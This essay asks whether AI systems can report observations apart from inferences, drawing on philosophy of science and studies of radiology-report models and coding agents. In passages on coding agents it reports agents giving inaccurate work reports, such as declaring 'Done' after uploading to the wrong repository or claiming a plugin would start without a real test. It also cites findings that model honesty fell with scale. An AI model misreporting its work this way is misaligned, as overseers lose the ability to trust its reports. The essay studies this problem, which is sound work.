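# Can an AI system separate what it observed from what it inferred?

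## What it means to report evidence apart from conclusions

People who rely on AI systems often ask them to report their evidence separately from their conclusions, which means distinguishing observation reports from inferences. An observation report presents something as seen, read or measured, before anyone draws a conclusion from it. An inference is a step from what the writer takes as given to a claim that goes further. The overseer is the person or system that reads the result and decides whether to rely on it. Both the philosophy of science and recent experiments on AI models bear on whether an AI system can keep the two sorts of statement apart, and how an overseer could tell.

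Suppose a hospital gives a model a chest X-ray and asks for a radiology report. Under "findings", the model writes that there is an opacity in the right lower lobe, a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should because something there blocks the X-rays. Under "impression", it writes "pneumonia". *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, UniRG-CXR from Microsoft Research, which writes both sections and was trained on more than 560,000 imaging studies.

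Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands, to fix a bug. The agent reports that the tests passed and the bug is fixed. It could have read the test result in the output of a command, but the claim that the bug is fixed goes beyond that output. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined a real session in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests had passed, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the developer wanted updated) did not yet contain it. The agent corrected this only after the developer questioned the report.

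### What the overseer hopes to gain

The most obvious benefit of reporting evidence separately is that it is easier to check than the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that the tests passed can find the line in the log in seconds, without forming an opinion about the bug, whereas checking that the bug is fixed requires understanding the program. The difference is smaller with the X-ray, since confirming an opacity takes a trained eye, but looking for one patch in one lobe is still less work than making a full diagnosis.

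Reporting the evidence separately also lets someone else redo the conclusion. Pneumonia is one of several things that can whiten a lung, so a physician who agrees that the opacity is there but knows the patient has had cancer may interpret it differently without starting over. If the diagnosis proves wrong, the hospital can check whether the model reported an opacity that wasn't there or mistook the cause of a real one, since the two errors need different fixes. In the session with the 225 tests, the test result was sound, and the error was in the inference from that result to "Done".

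These benefits apply only to what the model wrote down. Four radiologists graded reports from four systems for Liu and colleagues. The best system, UniRG-CXR, averaged 0.292 clinically significant false findings and 0.875 clinically significant omissions. A reader who compares each listed finding with the image will catch the false ones. But the report gives no sign of what it omits, so the reader has to go over the whole image to find an omission, which is the work the split was supposed to save.

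Human institutions ask for much the same separation. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format in which the radiologist describes the findings and then gives an impression, which it explains as "conclusion or diagnosis". But the college warns that interpretations "may appear anywhere in a radiology report", including the findings. It identifies an interpretation by its content and the intellectual activity behind it, not by its heading. The college also ties observation to having been present, so a technologist may pass on what he or she noticed while acquiring ultrasound images but should not routinely offer observations on images that somebody else acquired.

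US intelligence agencies work under a similar rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, and explain how the judgment would be affected if it were false. A report divided only into evidence and conclusions has no place for assumptions. For example, an agent that reports "the tests passed" and concludes "the bug is fixed" leaves out the assumption that the tests exercise the bug, and a developer who checks the test result in the log still hasn't verified that assumption.

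### The doubt

There is reason to distrust this separation in a model's report, because the same trained network writes both the "findings" and the "impression". In UniRG-CXR, one process produces both "opacity" and "pneumonia", so whatever distorts the second may already have distorted the first. Training did not give the findings any special tie to the image either, since Liu and colleagues rewarded the model for agreement between its report and a radiologist's written report. Dividing the work between two networks helps less than one might expect. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) evaluates several systems, including Med-CXRGen, which uses one trained network for findings and another for impressions. In that evaluation, the second network received the image and the clinical background but not the first network's findings, so its conclusion did not rest on the evidence reported with it.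 Human observers face a related difficulty. Many philosophers regard all observation as theory-laden, meaning that it is shaped by what the observer already believes, expects or has concepts for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) extends this point even to thermometer readings.

### How a model turns an input into a report

How serious the doubt is depends on some mechanics. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and a weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output misses its target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. No programmer writes those features in. Parametric knowledge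 is what a model carries in its trained weights, and for an X-ray model it will include a good deal about what radiologists usually write and which findings usually go with which diagnoses. (Engineers call the running of a trained model "inference", which has nothing to do with inference in the sense of drawing a conclusion.)

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The context is everything the model receives in the current session, including instructions, documents, images and its own earlier output. Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model that Liu and colleagues adapted, accepts a context of up to 256,000 tokens, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

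An X-ray model usually receives more than the X-ray. UniRG-CXR also receives the reason for the examination and, where they exist, the patient's previous image and report. A phrase in the new findings could therefore come from the new image, the old image, the old report or the model's weights, and it would read the same in each case. Liu and colleagues compared several models with a baseline that copied the previous report. UniRG-CXR clearly beat this baseline, while GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma barely did. The researchers take the narrow margins as a sign that those three models used the old report as a shortcut. A narrow margin does not prove copying, because a model that read the new image badly might score about as well, but an overseer who saw only the findings could not tell which had happened.

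Images go through an additional stage. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, has three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into a grid of numerical features. A small merging network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. The developers of Qwen3-VL first trained the merging network alone, then trained all three parts together. Training the model to produce the right text therefore shaped the encoder too, so one cannot assume that it records images neutrally.

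The language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. When the model reaches "pneumonia", the context already contains the image and the word "opacity", and both can influence what comes next. But the network could already have computed something equivalent to "pneumonia" before it wrote "opacity", so the order of the words doesn't guarantee that the observation came before the diagnosis. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the report itself, and the diagnosis may appear there first.

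A coding agent adds tool calls. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs it, adds the output to the context and keeps a copy in a log. The image file and the logged tool output are both input records, meaning data that the model received and that is stored outside it. The log is easier to use because it is already text, so a developer can check the agent's sentence against it almost word for word. Comparing "opacity" with an array of pixels takes another trained observer, human or machine. However, the model chooses which commands to run, so even a perfectly accurate log may record the wrong test.

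### Sincere, accurate, or observed

An overseer who asks whether a report is "honest about its evidence" may be asking several things, including whether the report matches what the model believes and whether it is accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions. It says a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to believe the statement. The model's belief is inaccurate when it differs from the truth. To avoid arguing over whether models "really" believe things, the researchers define a belief as the answer a model gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, provided the answer stays consistent across related questions.

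The overseer reads only the agent's statement. That statement is true if it matches the agent's belief and the belief matches the truth, but a statement that matches the belief can still be a sincere mistake. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that models can sincerely misdescribe even their own actions, so an agent may report in good faith that a test passed and be wrong. A correct report doesn't establish sincerity either, because a model that holds a false belief about a yes-or-no question and lies about it states the truth. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

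Whether a statement is an observation or an inference depends on its provenance, the recorded origin of the claim, and cannot be settled by comparing S, B and T. "Pneumonia" can be sincere, true and an inference, and so can "the tests passed". For example, an agent might judge its change harmless and write that the tests passed without running them. When the developer runs them, they do pass. The agent believed what it wrote and was right, but nobody had observed the result when it wrote that. The same words would have reported an observation if the agent had taken them from the test output. A description of an image that nobody supplied raises the same problem, and so does a false report of work done.

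Headings don't reliably separate observations from inferences. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of a medical model that describes findings as "objective observations" and impression as "clinical interpretation". A few lines later, in a step headed as image observation, the model reports no blunting of the costophrenic angles (the sharp corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs) and adds "so no pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lung. The "so" marks an inference in the middle of the observations. In a sample report in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the findings already include a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a small effusion and an enlarged heart, and the impression repeats them in nearly the same words. An overseer who treated those findings as independent support for the impression would count the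 same claims twice.

Yang and colleagues give an example of how to improve a report. An agent had rebuilt a plugin and tested it outside the program that normally loads it, using a stand-in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. Their version of the report keeps the measured time, mentions the stand-in, and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". A developer can confirm all of this from the log. The X-ray report contains no observation quite so free of interpretation, because "opacity" is already a trained reader's word for a pale patch on a film.

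## Why philosophers came to doubt pure observation

Someone who finds "opacity" too interpretive can say "pale patch" instead, or, with still less interpretation, "this region is lighter than the region beside it". The logical empiricists, a movement of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, hoped that removing interpretation in this way would eventually produce observation sentences that people could accept regardless of which theory they held. These sentences would then serve as a neutral base for testing theories.

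The logical empiricists focused on sentences because they thought of testing as a matter of logic, and a flash of light can't logically contradict a theory until someone reports it in a sentence. In their procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a scientist starts with the laws of a theory and adds starting conditions, auxiliary hypotheses, and rules that connect theoretical words to observable things. From these she derives an observation sentence that should be true, and she compares it with the sentence an observer wrote down. The comparison is fair to rival theories only if she can accept the observer's sentence without already committing herself to one of them.

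The logical empiricists also had a political reason for their view of observation. Nazi ideologues held that Jews and "Aryans" thought in fundamentally different ways, and that Einstein's physics was therefore unsuitable for German students. The empiricists replied that an observation report counts for or against a theory in the same way no matter who reads it.

### Private experience or public fact

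In 1952 Carl Hempel, one of the movement's leading members, considered two answers to the question of what an observation sentence reports. The first, held by phenomenalists, is that it reports the observer's own experience. They argue that nobody should be more confident of a conclusion than of the best reasons for it, and that an observer can be certain only of how things appear to her. But no one else can check such a report. If a chemist writes down how a litmus solution looked to her, a colleague cannot find out whether her experience was the one he would describe in those words. People's words for experiences are also too coarse to test a theory that depends on fine differences.

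Hempel preferred sentences that report public physical facts, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, or the clicking of an amplifier connected to a Geiger counter. Anyone in the room can confirm these facts but can also be wrong about them, so his choice gives up the certainty that made private experience attractive.

The Vienna Circle, the core of the movement, had faced the same choice in the early 1930s, when its members argued about "protocol sentences", named after the record, or protocol, that a scientist keeps during an experiment. Rudolf Carnap at first treated these as direct records of experience that needed no further justification. Otto Neurath objected that no sentence is exempt from justification. His model protocol named the observer and the time, and stated that Otto had perceived a table in the room. Since Otto might have been lying or hallucinating, scientists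 could reject his protocol if it clashed with enough of what they otherwise accepted. Moritz Schlick thought this disconnected science from the world, because a consistent fairy tale would then be as acceptable as physics. He looked for certainty in what he called affirmations, such as "here now blue", which an observer cannot get wrong at the moment of making them. But an affirmation loses its certainty as soon as somebody writes it down, as Schlick conceded, so nobody can store that certainty or pass it on. Carnap moved towards Neurath's view and came to regard the choice of protocol sentences as a matter of convention.

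Schlick's affirmations don't help anyone who works from written reports. An overseer reads the sentence after the moment of observation has passed, and can only treat it as Neurath treated Otto's protocol, as testimony that has a stated source but may still be wrong. The search for a universal observation language also failed, and most philosophers gave it up. By then, W. V. O. Quine and Wilfrid Sellars had argued that nobody could separate experience cleanly from theory.

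By the 1960s critics were saying that theory shapes observation. The phrase "theory-laden" covers several claims that need different arguments. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) reproduces a list of six from the philosopher Harold Brown. Four claims matter most for observation reports: that theory guides what people attend to, that it alters what they experience, that it fixes the meaning of their words, and that a reading is not evidence of anything without it.

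### What people attend to

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian sees a stone falling under constraint, so he measures its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo sees the swing as part of a circle, so he measures the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, but nobody could work out Galileo's results from the Aristotelian's measurements.

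In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Brewer and Lambert compare the philosophers' claims with evidence from psychology and the history of science. One of their examples is the astronomer James Christy's discovery of Pluto's moon Charon. In 1978 he noticed it as a fuzzy region beside Pluto in several photographs. He went back to older photographs, many of which he had already studied closely to calculate Pluto's orbit, and this time he could follow the fuzzy region as it moved.

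So an accurate report can still mislead through what it leaves out, though the omission can sometimes be corrected later. Christy could correct his because the photographs still existed. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd describes a worse case, a study of stumptail macaques in which the equipment started recording female orgasms only when the male's heart rate triggered it. The researcher knew that most of these orgasms happened among females alone, but told Lloyd he was only interested in the important ones. Later readers couldn't find the missing cases in his data because the equipment had never recorded them.

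Theory does not completely control attention either. Aristotelian astronomy ruled out new stars, but in 1572 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe noticed a bright one, now known to be a supernova.

### What people experience

A selective observer may see what everyone else sees but overlook some of it. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, made the stronger claim that observers' beliefs can affect what they see. He imagined Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun circles the earth, watching the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth circles the sun, and asked whether they see the same thing.

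Hanson accepted that in one sense Tycho and Kepler see the same thing at dawn. The same light reaches their normal eyes, and they could draw identical sketches of a bright disc on the horizon. But he denied that they share an observation and differ only in how they interpret it. Interpreting, he argued, is something a person can be halfway through, as when slowly making out a machine in fog. Nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a line drawing of a cube as a box viewed from above. The drawing flips from one box to another, while the lines and the image on the retina stay the same. Hanson concluded that the organisation of what one sees had changed, without any separate act of interpretation. In the same way, he thought, Tycho sees the sun begin its journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun.

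Hanson's step from the cube to the dawn is weak. He admitted that the sun has no reversible perspective, and he gave no evidence that it looked different to the two men. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that "see" can mean either taking in a scene or recognising what it is. It isn't puzzling that two people can look at the same house when only one of them knows it as a childhood home. Experiments have to settle whether belief changes how things look, and Kuhn relied on one.

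In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students playing cards in flashes lasting from 10 milliseconds to one second. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. On average, the students identified normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114 milliseconds. Before they identified the trick cards correctly, all but one student reported a trick card as a normal one, sometimes quite confidently. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

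Kuhn took such experiments as a sign that things look different to people with different concepts. After a scientific revolution, he wrote, the scientist "works in a different world". *What is Kuhn's Problem?* contrasts this with Hanson's view that coming to see something differently is a rational process.

The card experiment doesn't quite show what Kuhn needed. Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, distinguish a perceptual experience from the belief a person forms from it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. A student who called a red six of spades the six of hearts may have had the experience of seeing hearts, or may have glimpsed something red and concluded that the card was a heart.

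Other answers are harder to explain as jumping to conclusions. Half of the students described red spades or clubs as purple, rusty black or some other in-between colour, although nobody expects a purple card. Only 15% gave such answers for ordinary red cards, which had the same paint. Still, a person who is unsure about a brief flash might say "purple" as a compromise without having seen purple. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and classes the outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

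If belief does change experience, two honest observers could give conflicting reports of the same scene, and neither could discover the influence by introspection. But people would not necessarily see only what they expect. With exposures of up to a second, Bruner and Postman's students eventually identified about 90% of the trick cards. Once they had encountered two or three, the exposure they needed fell by more than three quarters. Siegel and Silins mention an even plainer example. Observers of the 1874 transit of Venus had trained hard on models to see the black drop effect, in which the planet's image warps and stretches, but most of them did not see it.

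### When expectation has a strong effect

Brewer and Lambert accept that theory influences perception, unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs cannot alter what the visual system produces. But they add that beliefs have a strong effect only when the stimulus is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge.

In one experiment, people looked at a drawing that can be seen either as a rat or as a man. Those who had first looked at a series of animal pictures were much more likely to see the rat, even though the series contained no rat. In another experiment, Gunstone and White dropped an iron ball and a plastic ball in front of first-year college students. Those who had predicted that the heavier ball would fall faster were more likely to report seeing what they had predicted than those who had expected a tie.

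The history of science has similar cases. For fifty years after Galileo's first drawing of Saturn, astronomers typically drew the planet with moons or handles, and none drew a ring. In 1903 the French physicist Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays. Observers looked for them by judging small increases in the activity of a spark. More than 300 papers followed. Then the American physicist Wood visited the laboratory and disturbed the apparatus so that it should have produced no N-rays, but Blondlot's observers went on reporting them. Brewer and Lambert doubt that the N-ray episode would have happened if Blondlot had built a meter with a clear reading.

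Their condition is plausible, though they reached it by comparing separate studies, mostly of people who were not scientists. Bruner and Postman did vary exposure time, which is close to varying clarity, and people answered correctly more often when exposures were longer. If the condition is right, some observation reports deserve more suspicion than others. A radiologist's expectations could well affect her judgment of a faint opacity, but expectations are unlikely to affect how anyone reads a test count off a screen.

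When a stimulus is clear, people's beliefs don't distort what they perceive, but can still affect how they evaluate it. Brewer and Chinn had people read passages arguing that dinosaurs were either warm-blooded or cold-blooded, then asked them to judge some data. People found the same data more believable when it fitted what they had read.

### What the words mean

Even an observer with perfect eyesight and no expectations has to choose words to describe what they see. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1965 that observation sentences get their meaning from theories, so a change of theory changes what they mean. "Mass", for instance, means different things in classical physics and relativity, because the two theories attribute different properties to it. Feyerabend concluded that at some stage rival theories will not share a single observation statement, and that no experiment can then decide between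 them, because no statement of the result is acceptable to both sides. Kuhn took a milder view. He thought that scientists on opposite sides attach some of the same words to nature in different ways, so they communicate only partially and share no neutral language.

What investigators report does depend on their training. When a patient has a fever and red spots, one investigator may report red spots, another measles symptoms and another measles, and each may be following the rules of their training. But Feyerabend's conclusion holds only if every available description of a result belongs to one side of a dispute or the other, and in well-documented disputes this is false.

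Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by trapping it over water in a graduated tube, adding nitric oxide and checking the change in the water level. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, a substance he thought burning things release. Lavoisier came to reject phlogiston and took the change as a measure of oxygen, but he still reported the same water levels as Priestley.

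Norton uses the term "winding back" for retracing the steps that produced a result until one reaches a description that uses neither rival theory. In 1926 the physicist Dayton Miller reported that he had detected the ether, the medium once thought to carry light, drifting past the earth. The neutral description was that the bands of light and dark in his instrument, called interference fringes, shifted with the time of day. Miller's supporters and critics could agree that such a shift, if genuine, favoured ether theories over Einstein's special relativity. Einstein suspected that temperature differences across the instrument had caused the shift.

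So the dependence of meaning on theory is no reason to expect deadlock, but it does imply that no wording is neutral in every dispute. "The fringes shifted" is neutral about the ether, but would not be neutral in an argument about what produces fringes. The report's writer has to know or guess which theories readers will want to compare. Winding back also requires records, and Norton concedes that these are sometimes missing. If Priestley had recorded only the phlogiston content of each gas, without the water levels or how he converted them, Lavoisier could not have used his results.

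### What makes a reading evidence

People can agree on a reading, and on what its words mean, and still not know what it is evidence of. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists cannot set theory aside while they observe, because they need it to adjust their instruments and interpret the readings. The physiologist Claude Bernard had wanted experimenters to put their theories out of mind while they recorded the facts. A physiologist who believes that certain nerve roots control movement, for example, must cut one and describe every movement that follows as if he had no opinion about nerves. Duhem thought this was difficult in physiology but impossible in physics. Physiologists also rely on physical theory whenever they use an instrument, as they rely on the theory of heat when they use a thermometer.

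A person reading a thermometer sees the height of a column of liquid. To turn that height into a temperature, she has to assume that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives figures for thermometers filled with three different liquids, which agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Three observers could each read their own scale correctly and report three different temperatures. They can't check the liquids against the true temperature unless they already have a thermometer they trust.

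Duhem concluded that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Something in Newton's system had to be false, but it could have been an assumption about how water acts on the particles rather than the claim that light consists of them. Similarly, a surprising temperature reading may mean that the patient is ill or that the thermometer is faulty. Anyone who accepts a reading of 38 degrees also accepts the physics that the thermometer relies on, usually without noticing.

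Readings that depend on theory can still serve as tests, because the theory behind a reading is usually not the one being tested. A mercury thermometer depends on the physics of expanding liquids, not on any theory of measles, so doctors who disagree about measles can accept the same temperature reading. The test becomes circular when the two theories are the same, as they would be if someone used that thermometer to find out whether liquids expand when heated.

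Even when an experiment relies on an assumption, its result may still contradict that assumption. When Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on oil drops, he assumed that charge comes in equal units. As the philosopher James Woodward points out, the experiment could still have shown that it doesn't. Duhem's own argument also allows for results that contradict a theory. Foucault's result forced physicists to give up at least one assumption, though they could choose which.

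Trust in an instrument can also outlast the theory that justified it. Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the microscope by showing the importance of diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small objects, but scientists kept trusting the images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, Ian Hacking argued that this was partly because they could manipulate the object while they watched it.

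### When theory does harm

Most philosophers of science now accept that theory and evidence are entangled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several who do so on different grounds. Lloyd finds "no pristine separation of model and data" in science. James Bogen argues that evidence which includes scientists' judgments is often more informative than pure evidence could be. Helen Longino is warier, and stresses that researchers' values as well as their theories have already shaped how the original data were selected and organised. An example from Siegel and Silins supports Bogen's view. Because of her training, a radiologist can see an early tumour on an X-ray where an untrained person cannot.

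Philosophers have therefore turned to the cases where theory does harm. Elizabeth Anderson asks whether the research "is rigged in advance" so that evidence against the favoured view could not turn up. Millikan's apparatus met that test, but his reporting sometimes did not. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside his data for one drop. Later he calculated the drop's charge, found that it didn't fit his other measurements and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out.

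Something similar can happen to a whole field. Brewer and Lambert describe how successive measurements of a physical constant cluster around one value until somebody gets a very different result, and later measurements then cluster around that. This can happen even if everyone reads their instruments correctly. Physicists call it "intellectual phase locking" and joke that experimenters keep correcting for errors until they get the "right" answer.

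When scientists cannot avoid relying on a theory, they can still look for signs that it is wrong. Physicists using the LIGO and Virgo detectors rely on models based on general relativity to pick gravitational-wave signals out of the noise, so it would be circular to treat an extracted signal as confirmation of those models. Instead, they subtract the signal and check whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. They also check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same properties for the objects that produced it. If general relativity described those objects badly, the remainder might contain a pattern, or the two sets of properties might differ.

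## Ways to define an observation that allow for theory

Physicists can discover that a theory has misled them by looking for a leftover signal, but this doesn't settle which of their statements count as observations. Several philosophers who accept that observation is theory-laden have tried to redefine the word "observation" rather than give it up, because people who disagree about a conclusion still need some shared statements to appeal to. Some define it by what happens inside the observer, and others by a community of speakers, the route from an object to a detector, or the question an experiment has to answer.

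### Perception that beliefs cannot reach

Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, argued for drawing the line between observation and inference inside the observer. He makes part of his case through an imaginary grandmother, who holds that people acquire beliefs in two ways, by using their senses and by inferring from what they already believe. Inference is a poor way to settle disputes because it persuades only someone who accepts the premises, and the more two people disagree about, the fewer premises they share. Two people looking at the same dial can agree on its reading without shared premises, provided their theories don't change what they see.

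Psychologists had given philosophers a reason to think that theories change what a person sees. Many arrangements of objects can cast the same pattern of light on the retina, so the visual system has to use assumptions about the world to choose one. Fodor agreed that this is a kind of inference, but he asked which of a person's beliefs the visual system can use. On the textbook explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system treats the arrowheads as the corners of solid objects, takes one line to be farther away than the other, and enlarges it to compensate. So it uses an assumption about corners but not the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal in length.

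Fodor calls a perceptual process encapsulated if beliefs and questions held elsewhere in the system cannot alter its output. Such a process may still draw inferences, but only from a limited stock of assumptions. Fodor's example is how people recognise sentences in their own language. If this process can use only the sounds and the grammar, a listener can observe that a sentence contains the word "the" but has to infer that the speaker meant to deceive John. Fodor also bet that "red" would turn out to be an observation term and "proton" would not. Physicists with opposed theories would see the same things, as long as vision has no access to either theory.

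Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that even if Fodor was right about vision, he had shown only that people share the same assumptions. Shared assumptions can be false, and building them permanently into everyone's eyes does not make them more neutral. Churchland called this "a universal dogmatism". Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that he wanted to explain how people with different theories can agree on what they see, and had never promised truth. The assumptions built into vision concern matters such as how solid objects project onto the retina, and few scientific disputes are about those. Fodor has the stronger argument, at least for human observers who all have much the same eyes.

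Churchland's other objection was that training changes perception, even if merely adopting a belief does not. People who put on lenses that turn the scene upside down are badly disoriented, and knowing what the lenses do doesn't help. After a week or so of moving about and handling things, they adjust, and the world is said to stop looking inverted. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Churchland also pointed to trained musicians, who can hear that a note is middle C, and to physics students, most of whom memorise Newton's laws without coming to see moving objects differently. The few who do have practised applying the laws.

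Fodor had already distinguished between influence at the moment of looking and influence over years of learning, and had conceded some of the second, since children in China grow up hearing Chinese as a language. He thought the lenses showed little more, because growing bodies have to keep readjusting the coordination of hand and eye, and people adapt to the lenses much less when someone wheels them about than when they can act on their surroundings. He also argued that Churchland had not shown that the musicians hear anything new, because they might only have learned new names for what they hear. Fodor admitted that nobody knew how far long training could alter perception, but he thought it enough if observers with ordinary differences in education could still agree.

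*Two Types of Theories (1995)* objects that Churchland doesn't properly separate the theories people can state from the low-level ones that training builds into their perception. If only training affects what people see, two scientists who trained in the same laboratory may see alike even though they hold rival theories, and scientists who share a theory may see differently if their training differed.

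Even the Müller-Lyer illusion might be a product of training. In the 1960s Segall and colleagues reported that students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, barely saw it. The researchers suggested that people learn the illusion by living among rectangular buildings. If so, upbringing would have shaped Fodor's favourite example of a process that beliefs cannot affect. McCauley and Henrich (2006) examined what this would mean for his view in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation*.

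Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this cultural explanation is almost certainly false. Animals of several species show the illusion, and so do people born blind who later gain sight. It also appears with curved lines and in senses other than vision. The cross-cultural evidence is inconsistent too. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the forests of India, and a weaker one among the English. Amir and Firestone's case is strong for this illusion and extends to a few others, but it doesn't settle how much training can change other kinds of perception.

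### Whether beliefs alter perception at all

Between 1995 and 2016, psychologists published more than 175 papers reporting that thoughts, wishes or feelings change what people see. One reported effect is that hills look steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl argued that none of these papers gives compelling evidence of such an effect. They don't count cases in which a person changes what reaches the eyes, such as by closing them, or in which the visual system applies its own built-in assumptions.

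One of their tests uses a mistake that art historians once made about El Greco. Some supposed that he painted stretched figures because an eye defect made him see the world stretched. But he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a study in which people recalled either ethical or unethical deeds and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Those who recalled unethical deeds gave darker ratings. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study with grey patches in place of the numbers. If the room had really looked darker, the patches would have too, and the difference in ratings should have disappeared. The difference remained, so the deeds must have affected people's judgments or answers rather than how the room looked.

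The test works only where a distortion would affect the scene and the measuring scale equally. Discrediting many studies doesn't prove that beliefs never alter perception, but it does move the burden of proof to those who claim they do.

If Fodor is right, though, that helps readers of reports less than it might seem. The people who recalled unethical deeds reported a darker room, whether or not they saw one. Fodor himself limited neutrality to appearances and said that a person forming a belief uses everything she knows. A written report normally states a belief, so expectations can enter it after an encapsulated process has finished. The same would be true of a vision-language model even if its image encoder were encapsulated.

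### Agreement among speakers

W. V. O. Quine avoided questions about inner experience by defining observation through what people say. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) he defined an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "It is raining" qualifies, but "He is a bachelor" does not, because two speakers looking at the same man may answer differently if only one of them has met his wife. The definition therefore excludes sentences whose acceptance depends on information that only some speakers have, but it allows any amount of theory that all speakers share.

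What counts as an observation then depends on who you ask. Chemists might agree at a glance that a solution contains copper, while other people would have no opinion. Quine accepted this, and added that including all or nearly all speakers of the language could give a fixed standard.

Quine also answered the argument that observation sentences get their meaning from theories. A child learns to say "that's water" as a single response to a situation, before she knows anything about molecules. A chemist uses the same sentence, but she connects the word "water" to a great deal of theory. He held that the sentence is free of theory when taken whole, as a response to stimulation, and theory-laden when taken word by word. Priestley and Lavoisier could both report the same water level in this way, although they would have disagreed about what water is.

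Quine came to recognise a technical flaw in the definition. No two people have the same nerve endings, so it is unclear what it means for them to receive the same stimulation. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he instead required each speaker to respond consistently to her own stimulation, and speakers who witness the same occasion to give the same verdict.

A more serious problem is that people can agree and still be wrong. Blondlot's observers agreed that N-rays brightened the spark. Quine could reply that their community was too small, since competent observers elsewhere saw nothing. Widening the group helps when outsiders would disagree, but not when everyone has learned the same mistake. The problem is acute for an overseer who asks five copies of one model to describe an X-ray, because the copies' agreement may reflect only their shared weights.

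### Reports that nobody has to infer

Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience could supply knowledge without any help from other knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he called this idea the myth of the given. Something "given" would have to do two jobs. A person would have to know it without knowing anything else, and it would have to support the rest of what she knows. One of his arguments sets out three claims that philosophers who believed in sense data, the supposed immediate contents of experience, wanted to accept together:

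1. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
3. People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because this means classifying it.

The first two claims imply that some classifying knowledge requires no learning, which contradicts the third. Sellars kept the third and argued that having a sensation is different from knowing something about it.

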